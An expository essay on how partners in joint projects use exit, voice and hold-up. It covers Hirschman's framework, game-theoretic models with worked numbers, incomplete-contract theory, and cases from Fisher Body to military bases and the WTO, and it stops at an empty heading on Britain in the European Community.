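# Exit, voice and hold-up among partners in joint strategic projects

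## How partners respond to a project they dislike: leaving, protesting or staying

In a joint strategic project, two or more states or firms share the cost, work and control of a technology that matters to their power or security. The United States and Britain worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, Britain and France built the supersonic airliner Concorde, and the American, Russian, European, Japanese and Canadian space agencies run the International Space Station. Firms form such partnerships too, as Microsoft did with the AI developer OpenAI. Partners come to need one another more as a project goes on, because each has spent money on it and left part of the work to the others.

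A partner in a joint strategic project may threaten to leave when its costs are higher than it expected or its share of the work has shrunk. The others often offer it a concession, but sometimes they let it go, or they ignore the threat and it stays anyway. Why partners threaten to leave and why the others concede are the subject of a body of theory that began with a book about firms and organisations in decline. Economists use the concept of hold-up, in which one partner exploits another's sunk investment to extract better terms from it, to study how the kind and location of each partner's assets determine who has leverage.

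### Hirschman's framework

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to declining quality in an organisation, such as a firm whose product gets worse or a school that teaches less well. One is exit, which in a joint project means leaving it or withdrawing one's contribution. The other is voice, an attempt to change the project from inside by complaint, bargaining, vote or veto. Either can prompt the management to act, since managers can learn of the decline from falling sales or angry letters.

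Economists of the time thought mostly about exit and political scientists mostly about voice, and Hirschman wanted each group to take up the other's idea. He criticized Milton Friedman, who had recommended school vouchers so that parents could express their views by moving their children to other schools. Hirschman objected that parents could express their views more directly by stating them.

Hirschman claimed that easy exit weakens voice. When a public school declines, the parents who care most about quality are likely to be the first to move their children to a private one, and they would also have complained most effectively. Without their complaints, the school may decline further. He also claimed that the mere possibility of exit strengthens voice, because a manager has more reason to listen to someone who could leave. This effect depends on the complainer's outside option, meaning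 what they would get by leaving.

Loyalty, the last term in Hirschman's title, is an attachment that makes a dissatisfied partner stay longer than is in its immediate interest. Hirschman treated it as an extra deterrent to leaving. A loyal member puts off its exit and has a reason to speak up in the meantime. The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that Hirschman had treated two decisions as one. A member first chooses whether to leave or stay, and if it stays, it must still choose whether to speak up, so a loyal member may be dissatisfied and say nothing.

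For four decades East Germany seemed to illustrate the first claim well. West Germany gave East Germans citizenship automatically, and even after the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, at least 10,000 people a year moved west. The regime pushed some of its loudest critics to emigrate, and organised opposition stayed weaker than in Poland. Then, in May 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, tens of thousands of East Germans left that way, and large crowds began to march in Leipzig and other cities.

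Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, concluded that flight and protest, which people had earlier experienced mainly as alternatives, had combined to bring the regime down. He had first pictured exit and voice as a seesaw, with one falling as the other rose, but now accepted that the relation was more complex. Some demonstrators shouted that they wanted out, others that they were staying. Activists in Leipzig told Hirschman in 1992 that one sense of the second slogan was "you won't get rid of us". Steven Pfaff and a co-author later found that, across East German localities, protest rose with emigration where emigration was low and fell with it where emigration was high. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, went on to develop a theory of how exit and voice together affect collective action.

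### When a protest wins a concession

Hirschman's book used no game theory, so it left open exactly when a threat to leave should work. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) answers this with a game. In the game, one side deliberately harms the other by taking something from it, whereas Hirschman had thought of decline as an accident that management would want to put right. The paper also uses "loyalty" to mean staying and putting up with the loss, whatever the member feels.

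Their players are a citizen and a government. A junior partner and a lead partner fit the same places. Suppose the lead partner has just moved a package of work from the junior partner's factories to its own, and count the value of that package as 1. The junior partner can leave, protest or put up with it. If it protests, the lead partner either gives the work back or ignores the protest, and in the second case the junior partner chooses again between leaving and staying. Three quantities settle the result:

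- E is what the junior partner gets by leaving, measured against staying on the worse terms, which counts as 0.
- c is the cost of protesting, and is always above 0.
- L is what the lead partner gains from the junior partner's continued membership, also above 0.

| What happens | Junior partner gets | Lead partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Junior partner leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Junior partner stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
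| It protests, and the lead partner gives the work back | 1 − c | L |
| It protests, the lead partner ignores it, and it leaves | E − c | 1 |
| It protests, the lead partner ignores it, and it stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. Once its protest has been ignored, the junior partner has lost c whether it stays or leaves, so it leaves if E is above 0 and stays otherwise. The lead partner can predict this. If E is 0 or less, the junior partner will stay either way, so the lead partner ignores the protest and gets 1 + L instead of L. If E is above 0, the lead partner gets 1 if it ignores the protest, because the junior partner leaves, and L if it gives way, so it gives way only when L is greater than 1.

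So a dissatisfied partner wins a concession only if it can credibly exit (E above 0) and the other side depends on it staying (L above 1). Clark and colleagues stress that a credible exit is not enough without that dependence, contrary to a common assumption that a good outside option brings power by itself.

In these examples, c is 0.2. If E is 0.3 and L is 1.5, the junior partner protests, and the lead partner returns the work because it prefers 1.5 to 1. The junior partner ends with 0.8. If L is only 0.6, perhaps because another supplier could take over, the lead partner would rather keep the work and lose the partner. The junior partner foresees this and leaves without protesting. If L is 1.5 but E is −0.2, the junior partner gets nothing. It would still get nothing if L were 50, because the lead partner's need gives no leverage to a partner that is certain to stay.

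If E is 0.9, the junior partner does better by leaving (0.9) than by protesting successfully (0.8). It therefore leaves without protesting, even though the lead partner would have been willing to give the work back. Partners with very good alternatives can leave this way before anyone makes them an offer.

The result assumes that the harm was deliberate. If the lead partner did not know that a design change had ruined its partner's production schedule, and would have avoided the change had it known, a complaint can work just by informing it, without a threat. Joint projects give rise to both deliberate and accidental harm. Hirschman's more hopeful view of voice suits the accidental cases, and the stricter conditions apply where one partner gains what the other loses.

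### Why silence can mean strength or weakness

The game so far starts after the lead partner has taken the work, which leaves unexplained why it would take work that the junior partner can win back. Clark and colleagues added an earlier move, in which the stronger side decides whether to take the benefit at all, and assumed that a protest would harm the stronger side too. In this version, a lead partner that depends on a junior partner with a credible exit leaves the work where it is, because taking it would bring either a damaging protest followed by a concession, or the junior partner's departure. The junior partner therefore keeps all the work without having to protest.

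Their example is the Wallenberg family, which reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "to be, not to be seen". In their view, a government that relies on such a family's investment will, without being asked, keep to policies the family can accept.

A partner with no credible exit also stays silent, but for the opposite reason. It knows that the other side would ignore a protest, so protesting isn't worth the trouble. East Germans were mostly in this position between the building of the Wall and 1989. The regime had built the Wall because it needed them to keep the economy going. Observers took their silence as a sign that the regime could do without their support, but it showed only that they could not leave.

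A partner's terms are therefore a better guide to its power in a project than how often it complains. A quiet partner is probably strong if its share of the work and say in decisions hold up year after year, and probably trapped if its terms keep getting worse.

In the longer version of the game, no partner would protest if everyone had complete information. Clark and colleagues attribute the protests seen in practice to missing information. A partner that can leave may overestimate how much the others need it, so it protests, is ignored and leaves. Missing information can also help a weak partner. When the lead partner cannot tell whether an exit threat is real, a partner that would never leave can make the same threat as one that would. From the payoffs in the table, if both kinds of partner protest, the lead partner should give way when the probability that the threat is real is at least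 1/L, which is two-thirds when L is 1.5 and one-third when L is 3. A bluff therefore works best against a lead partner with a great deal to lose, and a weak partner has good reason to keep others unsure of its alternatives.

### When members think it worth speaking up

An earlier paper, *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006), looks more closely at when members will protest, treating voice as organising in order to bargain. Members and leadership divide something worth 1. If the members leave, they get qC and the leadership gets qL, which add up to less than 1, so leaving wastes some of the value. The leadership makes unorganised members a take-it-or-leave-it offer of qC, just enough to keep them. Organising lowers the members' payoff by w but lets them bargain, and Gehlbach assumed that the two sides then split evenly the value that leaving would have wasted. The members' share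 becomes (1 + qC − qL)/2, before subtracting w. They gain from organising when w is less than (1 − qC − qL)/2.

The table works through three cases with w at 0.3.

| Members' exit payoff (qC) | Leadership's payoff if they leave (qL) | Members' share if silent | Members' share if organised, less cost | What members do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | Stay silent |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.25 | Organise |
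| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | Stay silent |

The second row differs from the first only in that exit would hurt the leadership more. The members now use voice because they can gain more by bargaining. Gehlbach noted that Hirschman had not emphasised this effect. He suggested a possible example in Russian workers in the 1990s, who often put up with months of unpaid wages. The arrears were concentrated among firms that dominated their local labour markets and had little to fear if workers quit, so workers had little to gain from collective bargaining.

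The third row illustrates Hirschman's claims that the option to leave discourages members from organising, but strengthens their voice once they have organised. With a better outside option, the members are quieter, yet they end up with 0.5 instead of 0.25. If they did organise, they would get 0.7 instead of 0.55.

If loyalty works as Hirschman described, by making exit more painful, it lowers qC. A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 moves the members from the third row to the second, where they start to protest but are worse off. Gehlbach called this kind of loyalty an exit tax. He contrasted it with a voice subsidy, a commitment to the organisation that makes it easier for members to organise and can leave them better off.

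The model is less decisive about 1989. Leaving became easier, which should have reduced protest, but protest also became less dangerous once the Soviet Union had declined to intervene in Poland and Hungary. Gehlbach suggested that the second change may have outweighed the first, or that the new East German leaders minded the exodus more than the old ones had. Those who remained may also have inferred from the exodus that the state was weakening, but the model cannot capture this because it includes no private information.

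The two models differ on what a partner can get when leaving would bring it nothing. With qC at 0 in the second row, organised members still obtain 0.45 by bargaining, whereas a partner in that position gets no concession in the game of Clark and colleagues. In that game, if the lead partner refuses, the project carries on with the junior partner still inside it. Gehlbach assumed that a failure to agree ends the relationship and harms both sides. His assumption seems to fit better where the next phase of a project needs every partner's signature, and theirs where the lead partner can proceed alone. This is one reason why a veto, which is voice with legal force, can be worth having even for a partner that would gain nothing by leaving.

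### A few partners instead of many customers

Hirschman wrote mainly about customers and citizens, each of whom is one of many. Losing one buyer barely affects a car maker, so in the game L is close to 0 for any single customer, and only a large group of customers can make the firm dependent on them. But a single government can make its partners dependent on it if it pays a fifth of a project's budget or builds the engines.

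A state also has little trouble organising, because it has a foreign ministry and a seat on the project's board. Both models leave out the problem of getting thousands of people to act together, which for most citizens is most of the difficulty of using voice. A state that keeps quiet probably does so because its terms suit it or it expects a refusal, and rarely because organising is difficult.

When a project has only a few partners, they can usually see a departure coming. A state normally debates its withdrawal at home and gives notice, so the others have time to make an offer. A firm, by contrast, learns of a customer's exit from its sales figures, after the customer has gone. A state can also leave gradually. Clark and colleagues count a member who stays but puts in less effort as having exited. By that definition, a partner has also exited if it formally remains a member but cuts its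 funding or recalls its engineers.

Finally, the lead partner can negotiate with each partner separately. The East German leadership in 1989 could not offer one policy to citizens who were ready to leave and a worse one to those attached to the place. Gehlbach based a test of loyalty on this distinction: loyalty works as an exit tax if leaders who could tell the two groups apart would treat the attached group worse. The leader of a small project often can tell them apart. Suppose it has taken work worth 1 from each of three partners, L is 1.5 for each, and only one of them would really leave. If the lead partner gives the work back to all three, it ends up with 4.5. If it ignores all three, it loses one member and ends up with 6. If it makes a separate deal with the one that would leave, it ends up with 6.5, and the two partners that were always going to stay get nothing.

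## How money already spent on a joint project gives partners leverage

The models of exit and voice take as given what a partner would get by leaving and how much the others need that partner. Both change during a project, largely because of what the partners have already spent. A government choosing an engine for a new aircraft can make several manufacturers compete. Once its engineers have designed the airframe around one manufacturer's engine, switching would take years of work, so that manufacturer can ask for better terms.

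### From many possible partners to one

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, used the example of a printing press to explain the problem. Its owner installs it for a publisher that has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and its purchase price works out at $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. The next-best customer at the same site would pay $3,500 a day. Once the press is installed, the publisher can claim financial difficulty and offer a little over $3,500, and the owner will do better by accepting than by changing customers. The publisher has then taken almost $2,000 a day that the owner needed to recover the purchase price. Without a second customer, the owner would accept anything above $2,500 a day, because moving the press elsewhere would bring in only $1,000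 a day after running costs.

The press is a relationship-specific investment, meaning it is worth much more inside one partnership than anywhere else. After running costs, it earns $4,000 a day from the publisher and would earn $2,000, its redeployable value, from the next-best customer. Asset specificity is the degree to which an asset loses value when it moves to another use or partner.

The press owner can also hold up the publisher. Because a newspaper has to come out the next day, the owner can demand more than $5,500 by alleging a breakdown or threatening to remove the press. Removing it would break the contract, but the publisher would lose readers long before a judge ruled. Klein and colleagues thought this explained who owned presses in the United States. Newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who could wait and could use a press anywhere in the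 country, generally did not. Magazine publishers came in between and tended to sign long-term contracts with printers.

Williamson (1985) used the term "fundamental transformation" for the change from having many possible partners to having only one. *Contractual Problems*, a set of teaching slides from Northwestern University's Kellogg business school, illustrates it with a cheque. Anyone will give five dollars for five dollars in cash. But if the holder uses the cash to buy a cashier's cheque made out to one named person, the cheque is useful only to that person, who can then offer less than five dollars for it.

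Williamson also distinguished several types of specificity, which Klein, in *Asset specificity and holdups*, lists. The examples here show how each could arise between partners:

- Site specificity: a power station stands next to the mine that feeds it.
- Physical asset specificity: a set of dies stamps the body panels of one model of car.
- Human asset specificity: engineers have spent years learning one partner's design.
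- Dedicated assets: a supplier has built ordinary capacity for one large customer and could not quickly find another.
- Temporal specificity: a delivery loses most of its value if it comes late, like the newspaper's printing.
- Brand-name capital: a reputation belongs to a joint name that neither partner could use alone.

### Who decides when the contract has a gap

A contract that covered every possible event, and that a court would enforce at once, would remove the danger. Real contracts are incomplete, meaning that they don't cover every situation that may arise. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) recalled how he and Sanford Grossman began working on this problem in 1983. They asked who has the right to decide what a contract leaves out, which they called the residual control right, and concluded that owning an asset means holding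 this right over it.

In Hart's example, a company builds a power station next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for the mine's coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine's owner is therefore free to supply high-ash coal and can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal. The company has to pay because coal from any other mine would have to travel much further. An undefined term can leave a similar gap in a contract, as "artificial general intelligence" did in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

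In Grossman and Hart's 1986 model, the station's owner foresees all this before building. It may then choose a site equally far from several mines and pay more for transport every year to keep its alternatives. Fear of hold-up does harm even if no hold-up takes place, because it deters investments that would have made the partnership more productive.

The station's owner could avoid the problem by buying the mine, since it could then order the manager to dig the better coal. But the purchase would weaken the manager's incentives. As the mine's owner, she could act on an idea for cutting costs and keep the gains, but as an employee she needs permission, and her employer can demand part of the gains in return. Whose investment matters more therefore determines whether the station should buy the mine, the mine should buy the station, or the two should stay separate. In 1990, Hart and John Moore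 extended the analysis to many assets and people. They concluded that assets that work best together should have a single owner, and that people whose skills are indispensable to an asset should own it.

Ownership gives much less control over people than over things. If only one manager knows how to run the mine, she can demand a large rise before she changes the coal, no matter who owns the mine. Hart and Moore later gave the example of a lender who puts $100 into a project that will yield $120 but is worth nothing without its manager. Halfway through, the manager threatens to leave. If the two have equal bargaining power, she can cut the repayment to $60, and a lender who foresees this will not lend. A partner that mainly contributes expert staff may therefore have a lot of leverage even if it owns very little.

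### What redeployable value does for an investor

Suppose one partner must spend 60 on assets that will raise the value of a joint project by 100, and the other partner's outside option is zero. The investment creates a surplus of 40. The partners agree that the investor will receive 80 and the other 20, so each gains 20. But a gap in the contract lets the other partner reopen the terms after the investor has spent the 60.

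A common rule for predicting the new terms, which Gehlbach also used, gives each side its outside option plus half of what is left. The investor's outside option is the redeployable value of its assets, r. If r is 10, the two sides split the remaining 90 equally, and the investor receives 10 + 45 = 55. This is less than the 60 it must spend, so it refuses to invest, and both partners lose their share of the surplus. If r is 30, the investor receives 30 + 35 = 65 and goes ahead. In general it receives (100 + r)/2, so it breaks even when r is 20.

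An investor may therefore prefer assets that suit the project less well. Suppose a more adaptable design would be worth 30 instead of 10 if redeployed, but would raise the joint value by only 92. The investor would receive 61 and build it. The surplus would be 32, compared with 40 from the design that suits the project better.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, considered this way of treating outside options naive. They argued for the outside-option principle that an outside option should affect the deal only if the bargainer would do better by taking it. An investor that can already expect 50, half of the joint value, gains nothing by threatening to leave for 30, because leaving would make it worse off. It therefore receives 50 whether its assets could earn 10 or 30 elsewhere, and in either case it refuses to invest.

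| Redeployable value | Investor's receipts under equal splitting | Investor's receipts under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55: refuses | 50: refuses |
| 30 | 65: invests | 50: refuses |
| 55 | 77.5: invests | 55: refuses |
| 70 | 85: invests | 70: invests |

Under the principle, if the investor's assets are worth more than 50 elsewhere, it receives that value and no more. It therefore goes ahead only if the assets would fetch at least 60 elsewhere, in which case investing carries no risk.

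*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) derives the principle from a game in which two sides take turns proposing how to divide a sum worth 1. Whoever refuses an offer makes the next one a period later, when the sum is worth only δ times as much, with δ below 1. If the proposer can secure a share x, the other side could secure x by refusing and proposing next period, which is worth δx today. The proposer must therefore leave it δx, so 1 − x = δx and x = 1/(1 + δ). When δ is 0.9, the proposer gets about 0.53 and the other side 0.47, and the shares approach one half each as the periods get shorter. The game can also let a side that has just refused an offer leave for good and take an outside option. If the option is worth 0.3, nothing changes, because that side would get 0.47 anyway. If it is worth 0.6, the proposer has to offer 0.6 and keeps 0.4.

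The right rule for a real negotiation depends on what pushes the partners to agree. They may fear that an outside event, such as the election of a government hostile to the project, will end the talks before they reach a deal. Each partner then compares an offer with what it would have if the talks collapsed. If that is its outside option, equal splitting is the right rule. If nothing threatens to end the talks and the partners are pushed to agree by losses from delay, each compares an offer with what it earns during the talks. An investor that can rent out its factory during that time still benefits from the factory's other uses. If the factory stands idle until the investor leaves for good, the outside-option principle applies.

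Delay also favours the more patient side. When the time between offers is very short, the split of the joint value depends on the two sides' discount rates, or how fast money loses value for them as they wait. An investor whose rate is twice its partner's, perhaps because it is paying interest on the 60, gets a third of the joint value instead of half.

The 1989 experiment supported the outside-option principle, which predicted laboratory deals better than the older rule did. But the theory behind the principle is sensitive to the details of the bargaining. Shaked found that if a side can leave as soon as its offer is refused, as in quick telephone deals, a threat that the offer is final may or may not be credible, and both outcomes are consistent with rational play. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, studied a seller who can deal with either of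 two buyers. If the good is worth 100 to one and 30 to the other, the principle predicts a price near 50. They found other equilibria with any price from 50 to 100, some with costly delay. The figures in the table are therefore best read as showing the direction of redeployable value's effect on the investor's receipts. It raises them under one rule, often leaves them unchanged under the other, and doesn't lower them under either.

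### Why the remaining members concede

The same arithmetic explains why members who want a project to continue make concessions to one that threatens to leave. A project might be worth 100 with every partner and 40 without one of them, perhaps because only that partner can build its engines. If the remaining members bargain as one, a breakdown would leave them with 40 and the engine builder with its outside option of 5, so an agreement is worth an extra 55. If the two sides split that equally, the engine builder receives 5 + 27.5 = 32.5 and the others keep 67.5.

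As in Gehlbach's model, a partner with a poor outside option does well because failure to agree would also hurt the others, who would rather concede a lot than end up with a project worth 40.

The money the remaining members have spent matters here only because, without the engine builder, they would have to redesign the aircraft and pay again for much of the work. They cannot recover the money whether the engine builder stays or leaves, and avoiding embarrassment over the waste would be a poor reason to concede. Before they fixed the design, another firm could have replaced the engine builder. If the project had then been worth 95 without it, the engine builder would have received only its outside option of 5. Its share has since risen by 27.5, although it contributes no more than before.

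If the remaining members now develop a second source of engines, the project becomes worth 80 without the original builder. An agreement with that builder then adds only 15, and the builder's share falls to 5 + 7.5 = 12.5. The remaining members would pay up to 20 for this second source even if they never used it. If it stays unused, the whole sum is a loss to the project, and Klein and colleagues counted such standby facilities among the real costs of hold-up.

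The outside-option principle gives different figures, but the substitute still reduces the engine builder's share. When the remaining members' alternative is worth 40, they cannot credibly threaten to go on alone, because an equal division of the 100 gives them and the engine builder 50 each. With the substitute, they can insist on 80, which leaves the engine builder 20.

These figures assume that the remaining members act together. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report an example, due to Shaked, in which three players take turns proposing a division and two must approve each proposal. If the players are reasonably patient, any division can be an equilibrium. When several members of a project bargain separately, they may therefore reach terms that no simple rule would predict.

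### Ways to reduce the danger

Common ownership is the most thorough remedy. A single owner of both sides of the project has no partner to hold up, at least over physical assets, but this arrangement brings the weaker incentives that Hart described. Sovereign states can rarely merge, and many firms would not want to.

Partners can also share the investment. If each partner in the example puts up 30 of the 60 and they later divide the 100 equally, each gains 20, and neither would gain more by renegotiating. Kellogg's slides contrast this with a joint venture in which one partner builds the plant and the two agree to share the income. That agreement is only another contract, and the partner that has not invested can try to rewrite it.

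Prepayment works in a similar way. When the redeployable value is 10 and the partners split equally, the investor expects to receive 55, so it will spend 60 only if it gets at least 5 in advance. The other partner can afford this, since it expects 45. Under the outside-option principle, the investor needs at least 10 in advance. Hart pointed out that prepayment only covers the part of an investment that a contract can describe. A power station's owner can accept money to build beside a particular mine, but the contract may not be able to specify how well the boiler must suit that mine's coal.

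Each partner can also put up something that it would lose by reopening the terms. In the example, reopening the terms raises the other partner's receipts from 20 to 45, so a deposit of more than 25 would deter it. Williamson called such arrangements credible commitments, and they work as mutual hostages when both sides have something to lose. Two states might each build a part the other needs, so that either could retaliate if the other demanded more.

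When only one partner has put up a hostage, an investment it would lose by misbehaving, the other partner may exploit its dependence. Klein and colleagues described an ice-cream chain, Tastee-Freez, that made its franchisees buy all their equipment except one patented part, which it rented to them for a dollar a month. The equipment had little resale value without that part, so a franchisee that let quality slip stood to lose its investment. The chain could also have exploited the franchisees' dependence. They thought it was restrained mainly because doing so would have made it hard to sell franchises to anyone else.

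Staged investment limits how much is at risk at once. A company might build three small power plants one after another instead of one large one, and stop if the buyer reopens the terms after the first. The buyer will keep its word as long as the later plants are worth more to it than a better price on the one already standing. This protection weakens towards the end, because once the last plant is running the buyer has no further plant to lose. If everyone knows this in advance, trust can fail at the earlier stages too, back to the first. Klein and colleagues thought that a reputation valuable in dealings with others, or a deposit held by a third party, could prevent this. A joint project that ends with one large delivery lacks the protection of reputation unless its members expect to work together again.

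### Disputes over the theory

The best-known case of hold-up is also the most disputed. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy substantially all of its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. This protected Fisher, which was about to build a lot of capacity for one customer. The price was Fisher's cost, excluding interest on capital, plus 17.6 per cent. Demand for closed cars then grew far beyond what either firm had expected, and by 1924 these cars made up more than 65 per cent of General Motors' output. Fisher was now selling many more bodies for each dollar of capital, at the same margin. Klein and colleagues wrote in 1978 that Fisher had also refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants, and that General Motors found the relationship intolerable and bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

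Ronald Coase, whose work on why firms exist had started this line of research, disagreed. He showed that Fisher had built all its new plants from 1922 to 1924 beside General Motors' assembly plants. He also thought that concern for future business usually keeps firms from exploiting one another. Klein replied that Fisher had used its reluctance to build those plants as a threat, and had agreed to build them in return for better terms. General Motors provided half of the extra capital and the price formula did not change, so Fisher earned the same margin on a smaller investment of its own. General Motors already owned 60 per cent of Fisher's shares, but had placed them in a voting trust over which Fisher held a veto.

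In Klein's later account, the 1922 hold-up moved a large sum from one firm to the other but did not cause any plant to be built in the wrong place. Some waste followed in 1925 and 1926, when the two firms could not agree on a new plant in Flint and Fisher kept supplying Buick bodies from Detroit. The case is stronger evidence that sunk investments shift money between partners than that they ruin projects. It also shows that protecting one partner can expose the other, since Fisher's leverage came from the exclusive contract meant to protect it. For the general claim, Klein also cites the economist Michael Whinston, who in 2001 described the evidence that firms integrate more where specific investments are larger as one of the great successes of his field.

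Klein answered Coase's broader point with the idea of a self-enforcing range. Partners know their contract has gaps, but they rely on each other not to exploit them because doing so would lose future business. A partner that would lose business worth 30 will pass up a chance to gain 25, but will take the chance if an unexpected change in the market raises the gain to 40. Hold-ups should therefore be uncommon and follow large surprises. Williamson had defined opportunism as self-interest "with guile", but Klein thought this misleading, because a partner can hold up another openly.

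Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a deeper difficulty in 1999 by showing that a sufficiently clever contract could often serve the same purpose as ownership. Suppose that a mine's manager receives more when her costs are higher, and that the power station can see her costs but cannot prove them in court. Her costs are 10 and she is tempted to report 16. The contract lets the station challenge her by naming 10. She then pays a large fine and must decide whether to supply coal at 13. If her costs are 10, she gains by supplying, which proves that she lied, and the station collects the fine. She would refuse if her costs really were 16, and the station would then pay a fine for its false challenge. Because she foresees this, she reports her costs truthfully and nobody pays a fine.

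Hart considered the technical replies, such as assuming that no third party can hold the fines and that the two sides can always renegotiate afterwards. These restore the role of ownership, but he was uncomfortable with such strong assumptions. He gave more weight to the fact that, eighteen years later, he knew of no contract that used such a scheme, and concluded that real parties are less rational than the theory requires.

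Hart and Moore had already proposed an alternative in 2008, in which a contract serves as a reference point for what each side feels it deserves. A side that gets less than the best outcome the contract allows feels aggrieved and "shades", doing a worse job while keeping within the terms. Suppose a buyer values a good at 20, and the seller's cost is either 10 or 16. A rigid contract fixes the price at 10, so no trade takes place when the cost is 16. A flexible contract lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16. When the cost is 16, the buyer pays 16. When the cost is 10, the buyer chooses 10, and the seller, who feels entitled to 16, shades. If the shading costs the buyer half of the seller's grievance of 6, and the cost is high one time in five, the flexible contract is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4 to the buyer and the rigid one 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the cost is high half the time, the flexible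 contract is better for the buyer, worth 5.5 compared with 5 for the rigid one.

Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested this with students. Sellers often shaded under flexible contracts, even though shading also cost them a little and buyers offered them more than the minimum. They rarely shaded under rigid contracts, which left them with almost no profit, apparently because they had accepted the price in a competitive auction. Buyers chose rigid contracts a significant part of the time and earned more from them. If sellers had been fully rational, they would never have shaded, and buyers would always have chosen the flexible contract. In a later version buyers could explain their intentions or renegotiate, which weakened the trade-off between the two kinds of contract but did not eliminate it.

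If partners in strategic projects behave in the same way, a partner that carries out a hold-up loses part of its gain. Suppose the contract in the earlier example allowed the investor as much as 80, but it received 55. If the investor shaded by half its grievance of 25, by delivering late or withholding voluntary help, the other partner would lose 12.5 of the 25 it had won. But governments often have few partners to choose from at the start, so they may not regard even the original terms as fair.

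Outside options matter in this theory too. Hart (2011), in *Noncontractible Investments and Reference Points*, showed that a buyer does not feel entitled to a price so low that the seller would rather leave. If owning assets gives the seller a good alternative when the product turns out to be valuable, the buyer expects a less favourable price and resents a high one less. Ownership can therefore be useful even if the parties are free to write the kind of contract Maskin and Tirole describe. Those contracts work by allowing many possible outcomes, and one side or the other can feel cheated of each outcome that doesn't happen.

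### Partners without a court

A firm can usually sue over a breach of contract, but this is much harder when the other party is a government. Kellogg's slides describe a consortium, with the Japanese builder Kumagai Gumi as a major partner, that contracted to build a $1 billion expressway in Bangkok and collect a toll of 30 baht per car. After the consortium had built 20 kilometres, the Thai government decided that this toll would be unpopular and announced one of 20 baht. The consortium applied international pressure and Thailand's reputation suffered, but the unhappy partners eventually sold their stakes.

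Courts can seldom force one government to pay another, and political scientists have used hold-up theory to explain how states respond. In 1996 David Lake compared how states provide for their security with how firms organise production. He likened an alliance to a contract between independent firms and an empire to a merger. Wikisum's *Lake*, a summary written by graduate students, describes the two costs he weighed. The first is the expected cost of opportunism, which is the chance that a partner will desert, drag its ally into a war or demand new terms, multiplied by the damage. This cost falls as control over the partner increases. The second is the cost of governing, which rises with control.

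Lake applied this to the two superpowers after 1945. Western Europe depended on the United States, so the United States had little reason to fear desertion. Ruling Western Europe would also have meant turning on its own allies. The Soviet Union had more to fear from its partners and already had troops in their countries, so it chose an informal empire. Lake offered this as an illustration and did not claim to have tested the theory. Nobody can measure the costs leaders expected or observe how the arrangement they rejected would have turned out.

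Most joint projects involve states that keep their independence, and for them the division of rights over particular assets matters more. Spruyt (2009), in *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America*, set out a theory he had developed with Alexander Cooley in *Contracting Sovereignty* (2009). States can separate the right to use an asset from the right to control it, and the state with the residual control rights has the advantage when they renegotiate an incomplete agreement. Military bases are the clearest example. The United States may use a base, but the host government retains the residual rights over the land, so hosts far weaker than the United States have driven hard bargains.

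The host's leverage grows when it has another partner to turn to. Before Uzbekistan expelled American forces from their base in July 2005, Russia had signalled that it would offer a security relationship with less interference in Uzbek domestic affairs. Spruyt expected a host without such an alternative to be more likely to keep the existing arrangement. The Americans had made a site-specific investment on land that Uzbekistan controlled, and Uzbekistan's outside option had improved.

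A state that foresees this will hesitate to sign an open-ended agreement, especially with a stronger partner. Cooley and Spruyt argued that the stronger partner can reassure it by giving the residual rights to a third party. Spruyt's example is the European Economic Community, whose members gave a commission and a court the power to settle the many matters that the short Treaty of Rome of 1957 left open. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was long and detailed, and left disputes to panels that the members convened case by case. Spruyt attributed part of the difference to the balance of power. The main European members were fairly evenly matched and needed one another. French steelmakers, for example, depended on German coke.

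Giving rights to a third party is also risky, because the third party can use them in ways the members did not intend. The European Court of Justice, for example, established that Community law overrides national law, although the governments had not clearly provided for this. The theory also explains more about what follows from an agreement than about why states choose it. Spruyt took their aims as given and accepted that some influences on them, such as the question of German reunification, were specific to the case.

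In *States Held Hostage*, Allison Carnegie (2014) tested the idea on many more states. She defined a political hold-up problem as a state forgoing a productive investment because it would let another state extract political concessions. For example, if a country's firms build factories to supply one foreign market, the government there can threaten to close the market unless the exporting country supports its foreign policy. Carnegie built a formal model and then examined trade between pairs of countries to see how membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) affected it. If WTO rules make such threats harder to carry out, membership should increase trade most where governments had most reason to fear them.

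She found that WTO membership increased trade most between politically dissimilar states, which differed in power, alliances or type of government. It also increased investment in fixed capital and trade in contract-intensive goods, whose producers rely heavily on particular partners keeping their promises. These results fit the hold-up explanation better than they fit a simple fall in tariffs, which would also encourage trade between friendly states. But countries choose whether to join the WTO, so some of the increase may come from pairs of states whose relations were already improving.

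## Threatening to leave or threatening to veto: Britain in the European Community

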